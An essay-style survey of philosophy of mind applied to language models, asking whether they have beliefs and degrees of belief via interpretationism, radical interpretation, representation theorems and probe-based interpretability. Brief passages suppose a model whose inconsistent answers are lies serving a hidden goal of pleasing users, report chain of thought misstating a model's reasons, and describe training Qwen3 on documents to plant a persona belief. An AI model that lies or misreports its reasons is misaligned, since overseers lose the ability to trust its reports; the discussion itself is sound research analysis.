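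Lederman and Mahowald's main argument is about names. They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, which develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The words a model produces have meaning only because people's words did, like the words on a photocopy. The view can accommodate new sentences without much difficulty. A program that swapped one name for another might print "Plato was born in 1564", a false sentence that perhaps no one has written before, but its words and grammar come from people.

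Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. In another version of the task, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular individual, so these cases are not puzzling if the model has such intentions.

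Lederman and Mahowald consider whether other people's intentions could make a model's new names meaningful. Human raters shape a model's later training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the naming task well enough. Developers may intend their chatbot's words to have meaning, but another team could build the same model just to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names. A user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random generator could produce the same prompt by chance. Readers' interpretations are the most promising candidate, but it is difficult to make them count for language models without also giving meaning to sentence-shaped marks that the wind leaves in sand, or to a frog's croak before wet weather that happens to sound like "rain".

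Even if no rival explanation works, the argument shows only that intentions explain the new names economically. An interpretationist can conclude from this that the model has intentions, because on her view there is no further question. A psychofunctionalist could accept that the explanation is economical and still ask what happens inside the model. Lederman and Mahowald think the argument puts some pressure on psychofunctionalists too, since anyone who denies that models have attitudes must either find a new theory of naming or deny that the names mean anything. Both options have defenders. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true even though its names are not connected to human chains of communication. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models' words mean nothing because models lack the right intentions, although readers can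 still learn from them.

An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper adds that the argument should sway people who are only partly convinced of interpretationism. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in interpretationism. Novel reference raises her credence that models have attitudes from 0.5 to 0.9 conditional on interpretationism being true, but leaves it at 0.2 conditional on interpretationism being false. Her overall credence that models have attitudes therefore rises from 0.32 to 0.48. But a model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre without being 70% confident of anything, so novel reference is no evidence that models have degrees of belief.

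### Agents that carry out long tasks

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, treats internal representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements for having beliefs. They find strong evidence of representations. One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible first moves. When experimenters removed all games with one of these openings from the training data, the network did equally well on them, so it had evidently learned more than a list of games.

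Interpretationists care more about whether a model's outputs are stable enough to explain as the pursuit of goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for this inconclusive. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues in which GPT models seemed to adjust strategically in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer.

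A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent answers are lies. The second suggestion needs independent support, because a hidden goal that is compatible with every possible answer cannot be used to predict which one the model will give.

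Coding agents, programs in which a language model can edit files, run tests and browse the web, provide newer and better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, often write a plan, follow it and change it when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the state of the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to carry out its plan. Long tasks strengthen the case because the same few ascriptions have to predict many different acts.

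Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open, for three reasons. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training produces shallow, competing tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The first reason should not trouble an interpretationist much, because employees also get many of their goals from other people, and a goal supports the same predictions wherever it came from. The second limits how long an agent's beliefs last, but a program can make them last longer by saving notes, as the Smallville agents did. The third is serious because it casts doubt on whether any one set of goals predicts what the agent does.

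An agent's behaviour on long tasks can also indicate whether its beliefs come in degrees. Suppose an agent has traced a fault to one file, a wrong edit would waste ten minutes, and a test to confirm the fault's location takes one minute. If the agent's credence that the fault is in that file is 0.95, editing immediately has an expected waste of half a minute, so it should edit without testing. At 0.80, the expected waste is two minutes, so it should test first. If the agent's checking followed this pattern as these times changed, a description of what it believed would leave much of its behaviour unexplained unless it included how strongly the agent believed it.

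### A giant lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves like a thinker but seems to have no thoughts. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine had no intelligence, even though it could pass for an intelligent person.

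Lederman and Mahowald discuss an easier case, the early chatbot ELIZA, and treat it as a lookup table. They say that if ELIZA fooled somebody for an hour, that person would be wrong to think that beliefs best explained its replies, because the lookup table also predicts its mistakes. Block's machine makes no such mistakes within its range. A small version would store every sequence of up to thirty symbols from the two-state source, each with the correct forecast. This table would have about two billion entries, and its forecasts would match those of a perfectly trained transformer. A functionalist can deny that it has credences, because none of its entries combines with others, and changing one entry changes only one forecast. But the short description that predicts the transformer predicts the table equally well, so behaviour alone gives an interpretationist no reason to treat them differently.

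One reply to Block is that nobody could build his lookup-table machine. If a language has 50,000 tokens and only one in a hundred makes sense at each step, there are about 10⁵⁴ sensible strings of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that converses well must work out its replies from reusable parts, so good conversation is strong evidence that the system is more than a lookup table. This reply defends the intentional stance as a practical test of belief, but not as an account of what belief is, because Block's objection to that account requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

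A better reply is that the pattern belongs to the programmers. They thought of every answer in advance, so the beliefs that explain the machine's remarks are theirs, as the beliefs in a letter are the writer's. Bibliotechnism is the same reply applied to language models, with the people who wrote the training text in place of the programmers, which is why new names matter so much to Lederman and Mahowald. But if the table came about by chance, as Swampman did, it would have no programmers. An interpretationist would then have to accept that the table has beliefs or count its internal workings against it, and the second option would bring her close to functionalism.

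### Network, character or product

It is also unclear which system we are interpreting when we talk to a chatbot. Suppose a network is continuing a text in which an unidentified speaker is about to name the capital of Australia. It gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, because the speaker is probably a geography teacher but might be a confused tourist. Either speaker would be certain of their answer. The 0.7 is therefore at most the network's confidence about who is speaking, not anyone's confidence that Canberra is the capital. The two possible speakers are like the hidden states in the small example.

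Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against using words such as "knows" and "believes" too freely for these systems. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects some readers' interpretation that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. The word becomes more appropriate as one moves up a hierarchy of systems. At the bottom is the bare network, which only outputs probabilities. A simple chatbot adds a program that samples tokens from the network and takes turns with a user. Further up are systems that can see images, search the web or run code, and at the top are systems that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. Unlike a simple chatbot, a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, then say what she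 found. Shanahan thinks that talk of belief is most appropriate in situations like this.

The small transformer is at the bottom of this hierarchy. It outputs 0.64 and never acts on it. Adding a sampling program would make it print a 1 on 64% of similar occasions, but a degree of belief doesn't guide action that way, because someone who is 64% sure of a 1 and wants to guess correctly should guess 1 every time.

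Keeling and Street argue that the believer is often the character, the person-like figure that a model plays in a conversation. They compare this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and her wish to keep the game going, which also account for the moments when they stop playing to discuss the rules. Adding separate minds for the queen and the bard would explain nothing more, so the queen has no mind of her own.

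If the network behind a chatbot's character were like Roberta, the character would lack a mind for the same reason. Keeling and Street deny that the network is like Roberta. Outside conversations, networks often produce output, such as strings of formatted data, that attributing beliefs and desires to them does not help us predict. Several networks may also contribute to one character's lines. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this makes a lasting companion an illusion, since one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, where its later states can depend on earlier ones regardless of which machine is running. For example, if a user tells the assistant off for being condescending, it may apologise profusely when it is condescending again.

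Keeling and Street contrast such characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can both predict whether a character will refuse a request and then find out, but two castaways would have no reason to agree on what Wilson thinks, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. Some characters are too thin for this to matter. If a prompt says only "You are a pirate", that instruction and the network's training to predict text are enough to explain the pirate talk. Keeling and Street claim only that richer characters plausibly have minds if interpretationism is true.

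Their case against a mind in the network is less convincing when applied to particular pieces of information than to a whole personality. Suppose a network can play both an honest geography teacher and a liar who always avoids the right answer. It must use the right answer in both roles, so there may be a pattern across all its characters that no single character explains.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread, which is a conversation and its associated memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes his comparison of this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart to the shopper even though machines around the world may take turns running it. The choice of system affects what it can believe, such as whether it can believe that a user's meeting is on Tuesday after she mentions it.

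| Candidate believer | Could it believe that the meeting is on Tuesday? |
|---|---|
| The trained network, identified by its weights | No, because the conversation does not change the weights |
| The copy running on one machine | Only while that machine is processing the conversation |
| The character or thread | Yes, while the conversation lasts |
| The product, including any saved notes | Yes, possibly in later conversations too |

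There may be no single right way to draw an AI system's boundary. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent choices, and an interpretationist can accept more than one if each reveals a pattern that the others do not. A researcher who probes activations needs to be more careful, because a credence that belongs to a thread or a product may depend on saved notes or search results that the probed activations do not reflect.

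Chalmers also has a way to discuss these systems without settling whether they really believe anything. He says a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that this is the interpretationist definition of belief, used to define a new term rather than as a theory of belief. People who reject interpretationism can therefore agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Lu is a historian. We could define a quasi-credence in the same way, but a system would have one only if attributing it improved our predictions. If "the chatbot quasi-believes p" predicts its behaviour as well as "the chatbot is 68% confident of p", the chatbot has no quasi-credence of 0.68.

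## Radical interpretation: credences as the best overall fit to the evidence

Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance usually knows roughly what the system is for and understands the words it produces. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could find out what a speaker believes, wants and means without knowing any of these things at the start. He called this radical interpretation. The solution is a set of beliefs, desires and meanings assigned together, and a subject's credences are the ones in the best set.

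### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson adapted a thought experiment by W. V. O. Quine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Undetached rabbit part" fits the speaker's behaviour as well as the obvious translation, "rabbit", since part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

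Davidson's interpreter tries to build a theory of when each of the speaker's sentences is true. Her evidence is which sentences he accepts in which circumstances. But he accepts a sentence because of both what it means and what he believes. If he says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word may cover hares, or it may mean "rabbit" and he mistook the hare for one. The interpreter separates meaning from belief by adopting the principle of charity, which here means assuming that the speaker is mostly right about what is in front of him.

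Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, extends the method to degrees of belief. The interpreter observes which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either means. If the speaker's preferences form a rich enough pattern, the interpreter can use decision theory to infer how strongly the speaker believes each sentence is true and how strongly he wants it to be, and can then use these results to work out what the sentences mean.

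Davidson denies that typed conversation alone could show that a machine thinks. An interrogator who sees only text may be able to tell that thought lies behind the replies, but not whether it is the machine's or the programmer's. She needs to watch the machine respond to things that she can observe too. Even then, a machine built to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range would mean nothing by it if it had never had any experience of dogs. A coding agent partly meets Davidson's demand, since the interpreter can open the same file, watch the same test fail and see whether the agent's words change accordingly.

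### Lewis's constraints

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) gives the interpreter far more evidence. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his internal parts, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts she must work out his beliefs and desires, both of which come in degrees, and the meanings of his sentences. Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis uses the imaginary interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine what Karl believes.

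Lewis constrains the solution with six principles, all taken from common-sense platitudes about people. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. More precisely, whatever he does at a given time should have the highest expected utility of the alternatives, where expected utility is the average value to him of the possible outcomes, weighted by his credences. Behaviour here means raw bodily movements, such as his fingers following a certain path. Signing a cheque is not behaviour in this sense, because "signing" already implies something about his intentions. A network's raw behaviour would likewise be the numbers or tokens it outputs, and describing it as "answering a question" would already be an interpretation.

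The principle of charity requires the interpreter to assign Karl the beliefs and desires she thinks he ought to have. A crude version gives him her own beliefs wherever possible. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in evidence. A single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, should lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly her beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single set of basic values should also produce her desires given her beliefs and his desires given his. The match is only rough because Karl's upbringing may have changed his method and values. For example, he may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or may have learned to like raw eel.

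The other principles concern language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears it. The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and preferably simple. What he is disposed to say should normally express what he strongly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. His credence in a proposition should be the same whether we express that proposition in his language or in ours.

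Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour and evidence, and then work out what his sentences mean. He thinks Davidson's method relies too heavily on speech. The small transformer has no language, so Davidson's interpreter would have nothing to start from, but Lewis's could at least try to ascribe credences to it.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues that we should interpret a subject as a member of its kind. If a pocket calculator is defective, a state that stores a particular number in normal calculators of the same model still counts as storing that number, even though it has the wrong effects in the defective one. Similarly, if damage to one copy of the small transformer stopped its later layers from using the state that encodes 0.68, the state could still be a credence of 0.68, because that is the best interpretation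 of the same state in the other copies. But this works only if the kind consists of copies of the same trained network. If it includes every transformer with the same architecture, no single scheme will fit, because the same activations play different roles in networks with different weights. Lewis accepts that a subject's attitudes can be indeterminate in unclear cases like this.

### Truth or reasonableness

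The two versions of charity treat a subject with misleading evidence differently. Suppose all of a language model's training text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An interpreter who wants the model's beliefs to be true will try to avoid ascribing this error, for instance by taking its word "Sydney" to mean Canberra. But if the model also outputs the sentence "Sydney has a famous opera house", the new translation makes that sentence false, so she will probably have to ascribe the error after all. An interpreter who wants the model's beliefs to be reasonable will ascribe a high credence in the false claim, because the model's evidence supports it.

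Charity as truth fits degrees of belief badly. A credence is closest to the truth when it is 1 in a true proposition or 0 in a false one, so an interpreter who aimed only at truth would never choose anything in between. If state B came next after a single 1, she would assign the small transformer a credence of 0 in A. Under charity as reasonableness, she would assign it 0.68, because a 1 supports that credence for anyone who knows how the source works.

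It also leaves open whether training text counts as evidence or training is more like an upbringing. If the text is evidence, a model trained on falsehoods believes them reasonably. But if training is an upbringing that forms the model's inductive method, the model may be reasoning badly from the prompt. Lewis includes both evidence and upbringing in Karl's history but gives no rule for separating them in a system that gets both from the same text.

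*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment in which researchers trained the language model Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The model acted as if the claim were true only when a system prompt told it that it was Qwen3, and this effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. A charitable interpreter of the network would therefore ascribe a low credence in the claim and a high credence that Qwen3 believes it, which are the credences the documents support. If she interpreted the character instead, she would have to ascribe a belief that the character's evidence contradicts.

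J. Robert G. Williams (not the Williams who wrote about structural correspondences) develops charity as reasonableness in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019). On his account, perceptual states and intentions first get their contents from their functions. The subject's beliefs and desires are then those that make its actions most reasonable given what it has perceived. Chalmers describes the result as teleosemantics for perception combined with interpretationism for cognition. For a network, this would mean settling what its inputs and outputs represent before asking about its credences. The chance-built copy of the small transformer would seem to have no credences, because without functions its inputs would not be evidence of anything.

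### From preferences to credences

Lewis's rationalisation principle specifies which choices fit a given set of credences and desires, whereas representation theorems derive credences and desires from choices.

Frank Ramsey's method begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If she does not mind whether she wins a prize on heads or on tails, her credence in heads is 0.5. The coin can then be used to measure how much she values other things. Something that she values exactly as much as a coin toss between two prizes lies halfway between them on her scale of value, and repeating the procedure fills in the rest of the scale. Finally, the interpreter looks for a sure prize that the agent values exactly as much as a bet on A. If the sure prize has value s, and the bet yields a prize of value g if A is true and h if it is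 false, then

credence in A = (s − h) / (g − h)

If an agent is indifferent between a sure 0.68 and a prize of 1 that it gets only if A is true, its credence in A is 0.68.

Leonard Savage infers credences from choices between bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on A than the same prize on B, she thinks A more likely than B. Comparing A with ever finer divisions of something like a wheel of fortune narrows her credence down to a number. Instead of bets, Richard Jeffrey uses the agent's preferences about which propositions are true. If X and Y cannot both be true, the value of "X or Y" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. So if she values X at 1, Y at 0 and "X or Y" at 0.68, she must think X a little over twice as likely as Y. Davidson builds on Jeffrey's theory because it needs only preferences between sentences.

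### The same choices with a different credence

Ramsey's calculation assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not A holds. If we drop that assumption, other credences fit her choices equally well.

| Credence in A | Value of a prize of 1 if A holds | Value of a prize of 1 if B holds | Expected value of the bet on A | Expected value of a sure 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
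| 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 3.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

For any credence q in A between 0 and 1, we can set the value of the prize at 0.68/q if A holds and 0.32/(1 − q) if B holds. An agent with this credence and these values will make the same choices as the original agent between any bets on A and B with prizes of this kind, because her choices depend only on credence multiplied by value, which stays at 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. A wheel of fortune does not help identify the credence, because a 68% chance on the wheel is also worth 0.68 to all of these agents.

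An agent can reasonably value the same thing differently in different states. An umbrella, for example, is worth more if it rains. Savage's theorem yields exactly one credence function because it represents the agent as assigning each outcome the same value in every state. Jeffrey's theory does not assume this, but its credences are unique only if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit.

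Lyle Zynda made a related objection in 2000. If an agent's preferences fit the credence function p, we can replace p with 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, so that a credence of 0.68 becomes 7.12. The new numbers violate the probability axioms, but if we also change the rule for combining them with values, they predict the same preferences. Zynda asks why p should be the agent's real degrees of belief. One could answer that 7.12 is just 0.68 on another scale, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, but this answer does not work for the agents in the table, because they disagree about whether A is more likely than B.

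Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems cannot define degrees of belief. Real people's preferences often violate the theorems' conditions, in which case the theorems assign them no credences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still considers some things more likely than others. They concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it by preferences. The small transformer may resemble the monk, since it has an internal quantity that tracks how likely A is and arguably wants nothing.

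Radical interpretation is less exposed to these objections than a theory based only on preferences, because charity also constrains which beliefs and values we attribute. Suppose the agent knows how the source works and has just seen a 1. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.68, and people's basic values rarely make a prize worth twice as much in one hidden state as in another. An interpretation that gives her a credence of 0.68 and ordinary values is therefore better than one that gives her 0.5 and strange values. Lewis was confident that we could usually find such reasons to prefer one interpretation. If two interpretations met every constraint perfectly and still disagreed about Karl's beliefs, he would conclude that we had missed a constraint.

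The computer scientist Bryan Wilder applies similar reasoning to language models. Any behaviour is rational given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so ascribing beliefs to an agent, even a predictable one, is useful only relative to a standard for what it ought to believe in its circumstances. In simple decision tasks, this standard can be exact. For instance, an agent's belief should summarise everything it knows about the unknown state, so once we know its belief, its actions should provide no further information about that state. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions and concludes that ascribing beliefs to them is useful, at least in these tasks.

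It is less clear where the standard should come from. Davidson points out that people do not agree on standards of rationality outside logic and decision theory, and that we can compare our standards with other people's only by using our own. Human interpreters at least share most of their evidence and upbringing with the people they interpret. An interpreter of a language model may have to decide how much its training text should count before she can say what the model could reasonably believe.

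### What a network chooses

All this assumes that the subject makes choices. One could treat the small transformer's output of 0.64 as a choice among the probabilities it could have given. That output minimises expected loss for a forecaster who is 64% confident that the next symbol is a 1 and weights all errors equally, but also for one who is 50% confident and gives errors 1.78 times as much weight when the next symbol is a 1. The training record supports the first interpretation, because the loss gave both symbols equal weight. Lewis's interpreter may use that record, but an interpreter limited to current behaviour may not.

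Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models give an interpreter enough evidence to assign them credences. They say that models, besides being unable to collect winnings from bets, do not plan far ahead, have no robust way of changing the world, and do not share our evolutionary or cultural history. They conclude that bets, scoring rules and radical interpretation all fail for language models.

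These reasons are weaker for coding agents, which plan ahead and change files. Such an agent has no money, but the time it spends on tests or loses to mistakes affects whether it finishes its task. The point about cultural history also seems overstated for systems trained on so much human writing. And an interpreter can reset a model's memory and offer it the same choice many times with different stakes, which she can't do with people.

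But an agent's choices reflect its credences and values together. In the earlier example with a one-minute test and a ten-minute mistake, an agent with a credence of 0.95 that only wanted to save time would edit without testing. If it minded a mistake as much as losing 25 minutes, it would run the test at the same credence, since 0.05 × 25 is 1.25, and an interpreter could wrongly conclude that it was less confident. The interpreter could estimate how much the agent minds mistakes by telling it that a fault is equally likely to be in any of 20 files and seeing how long a test it is willing to run before it edits one. This assumes that the agent believes the stated odds, so the interpreter still needs charity to infer its credences from its choices.

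### Interpreting with the mechanism in view

Chalmers sees research on AI systems as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter relied on behaviour, and Lewis's had all the physical facts. Someone interpreting a neural network can have nearly all the computational facts, including its weights, activations and training history, which makes Lewis's impossible task something researchers can attempt. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for using these facts to find a system's beliefs, desires and credences.

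The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might read "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win", followed by the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible. The log could not be complete, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. It would have to include only active or important attitudes.

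Current methods fall well short of this, and Chalmers finds a different weakness in each:

| Method | What it can do | Main limits as a thought log |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation to find where a fact matters | Helps researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome | Handles one known fact at a time; the edit does not carry over to "Rome has a tower called ..." |
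| Probes | Decode propositions, such as which Othello squares are occupied | Usually need to know the truth in advance and a separate probe for each proposition |
| Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features out of millions | Find features for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, without a list drawn up in advance | Find concepts more readily than whole propositions |
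| Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out | Comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often misstates the model's reasons and leaves things out |

These methods do not yet help much with credences. Chalmers notes that causal tracing and probing focus on states resembling belief or knowledge and do not obviously extend to goals or probabilities. Probing has made some progress towards identifying whole propositions. Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country, and could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But this produces a list of propositions without showing how confident the model is of each.

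Access to the mechanism could still help us choose between the packages in the table. Suppose a network decides whether to accept a bet by multiplying two numbers, one that changes with the evidence and one that changes only with the size of the prize. If the first number is 0.68 after a 1, and the network also uses it to forecast symbols with no prize at stake, that strongly supports a credence of 0.68. If the network only ever computes the product, there may be no fact about how much of it is credence and how much is value. Lewis suggests that when several interpretations tie for best, we can ascribe only what they agree on. We could then say which bets the network prefers, but not how likely it thinks A is.

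Behavioural evidence is still necessary, as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues. Calling a number a credence implies something about what the system would do if the number changed. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, worries that interpreters will ascribe psychological states too freely, as when someone explains a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat. DeVita proposes describing an AI system only as taking in queries, drawing on information and producing outputs, with a certainty estimate between 0 and 1 where appropriate. This avoids the word "belief", but the estimate must still be about something, and finding out what takes the same work as it would for a belief.

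### Recovering the drivers of choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) try to infer the pattern behind models' choices from behaviour alone. They start from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, the view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the system is like inside.

Each model chose between two options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In one set of problems, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would benefit patients most over five years. Other sets concerned public policies and software. Neither option was ever better on all four attributes. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni tested four models, with and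 without extended reasoning, on 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. They varied the order of the attributes and options and sampled each version three times.

They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices in each set:

log odds of choosing option A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Suppose β₀ is 0, the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and equal on the other attributes. The log odds of choosing A are then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, a probability of about 62%. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice, which here is efficacy.

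On the test problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Predicting that a model would choose the option that was better on more attributes was 17% less accurate. However, the attribute that a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the driver was barely ahead of the next attribute (42.0% of cases) than when it was far ahead (11.0%). When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

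To find out which was the better guide, they took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed, and removed information about one or the other from the problem. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. The regression was therefore usually closer to what the choice depended on, although the named attribute often mattered too. Similarly, *The Personality Illusion* found that models' reports of their own personality traits did not reliably predict their behaviour. These mismatches pose a difficulty for Lewis's principle that what a subject says should normally reveal what it believes, at least when the subject is talking about its own reasons.

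Freedman and Toni claim only that the models have a weak form of superficial belief, limited to decisions of this kind. Even that description may not be quite right, because the regression does not separate belief from desire. A large weight on safety could mean that the model values safety highly for its own sake, or that it thinks safety is likely to affect patients' health after five years. The 62% in the example does not distinguish these possibilities, because it is how often the model would choose an option, not how confident it is of anything. An experimenter could help distinguish them by telling the model that, in a large trial, a drug's safety rating made no difference to patients' health five years later. If the weight on safety then fell sharply, much of it probably reflected a belief about what helps patients.

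## Does the network use the probability that a probe decodes?

A network could forecast as if it had a credence of 0.68, and a probe could decode 0.68 from its activations, without the forecast depending on what the probe decoded. How much this would matter depends on the account of belief. On a functional-role account, a state that makes no difference to later processing is not a credence. On Shea's account, such a state has no content because it cannot help to explain the network's success. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour can still ascribe the credence, because the forecasts are the same whichever activations produce them.

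Researchers who look inside networks mostly follow the functionalists, at least in method. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, they pick a candidate state, list the functions commonly attributed to belief, and check whether the state performs them. A probe can show whether a state varies with the evidence, but finding out what the state does requires a different kind of experiment.

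### What decoding leaves open

A probe can recover a posterior even from a network that has learned nothing. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The sources came in easy, medium and hard versions, which all moved between states in the same way but differed in how much the symbols revealed about the state. In the easy version the symbols were good clues, and in the hard version every state emitted nearly the same mixture of symbols. X trained five networks on each version, until their average loss was within about 0.02 of the lowest possible. Linear probes recovered the correct posterior with an R² of 0.93 in the easy version, 0.85 in the medium and 0.78 in the hard.

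X also fitted the same kind of probe to transformers with the same architecture but untrained, random weights, and to a list of the last four symbols. The table gives the average error of the decoded posterior, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
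| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe decoded the posterior about as well from the untrained networks as from the trained ones, and better from the list of symbols than from either. An untrained network doesn't use a posterior, since its forecasts are arbitrary. But its random layers still carry the recent symbols forward, and in these sources those symbols almost determine the posterior, so the probe can calculate it itself.

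Shai and colleagues shuffled the targets in their Mess3 experiment, but this does not rule out that a probe could also decode the posterior from an untrained network. Shuffling breaks the link between sequence and posterior, while an untrained network preserves it. Their finding that the fractal was missing early in training is better evidence, but it shows only that training put the posterior into a form that a probe can read.

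### How an intervention tests use

An intervention changes the activations while the network processes an input, without changing the input. In the two-state example, if the later layers use the encoded posterior, lowering it should lower the forecast for another 1 by half as much. If the forecast stays the same, the later layers do not use that direction in the activations, even if a probe can accurately decode the posterior from it.

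A change in the output is by itself weak evidence that the network uses the decoded probability. Adding a large enough vector almost anywhere will change the output, and adding one near the last layer may do little more than edit the logits. If adding a vector changes a credence, it should have effects of a predictable size on everything that depends on that credence.

The intervention may also push the network into states that it never enters by itself. In the two-state source, even an endless run of 1s raises the posterior for A only to 0.85. An experimenter who sets it to 0.95 gives the later layers a value that no training sequence could have produced. Those layers may then produce nonsense even if they normally use the posterior, or produce sensible output by a route that they never otherwise take. Copying activations from another input is a partial safeguard, because the network produces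 those activations by itself.

### Small networks

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out from theory how a one-layer transformer should build its posterior, then checked the trained network against the prediction without intervening on its activations. If a Mess3 source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the attention that a symbol receives should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back. At x = 0.15, each step should leave 55% of the attention from the step before, and the trained network followed this pattern closely.

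When x is above one third, the factor is negative. At x = 0.5 the source never stays in the same state, so the second-to-last symbol is evidence against its own state, and the symbol before it is evidence for its own state. A single attention head computes one set of weights, none of which can be negative, so it should be unable to do the calculation. Networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the geometry and forecast worse. Networks with two heads formed the correct geometry, with one head handling the odd distances and the other the even ones.

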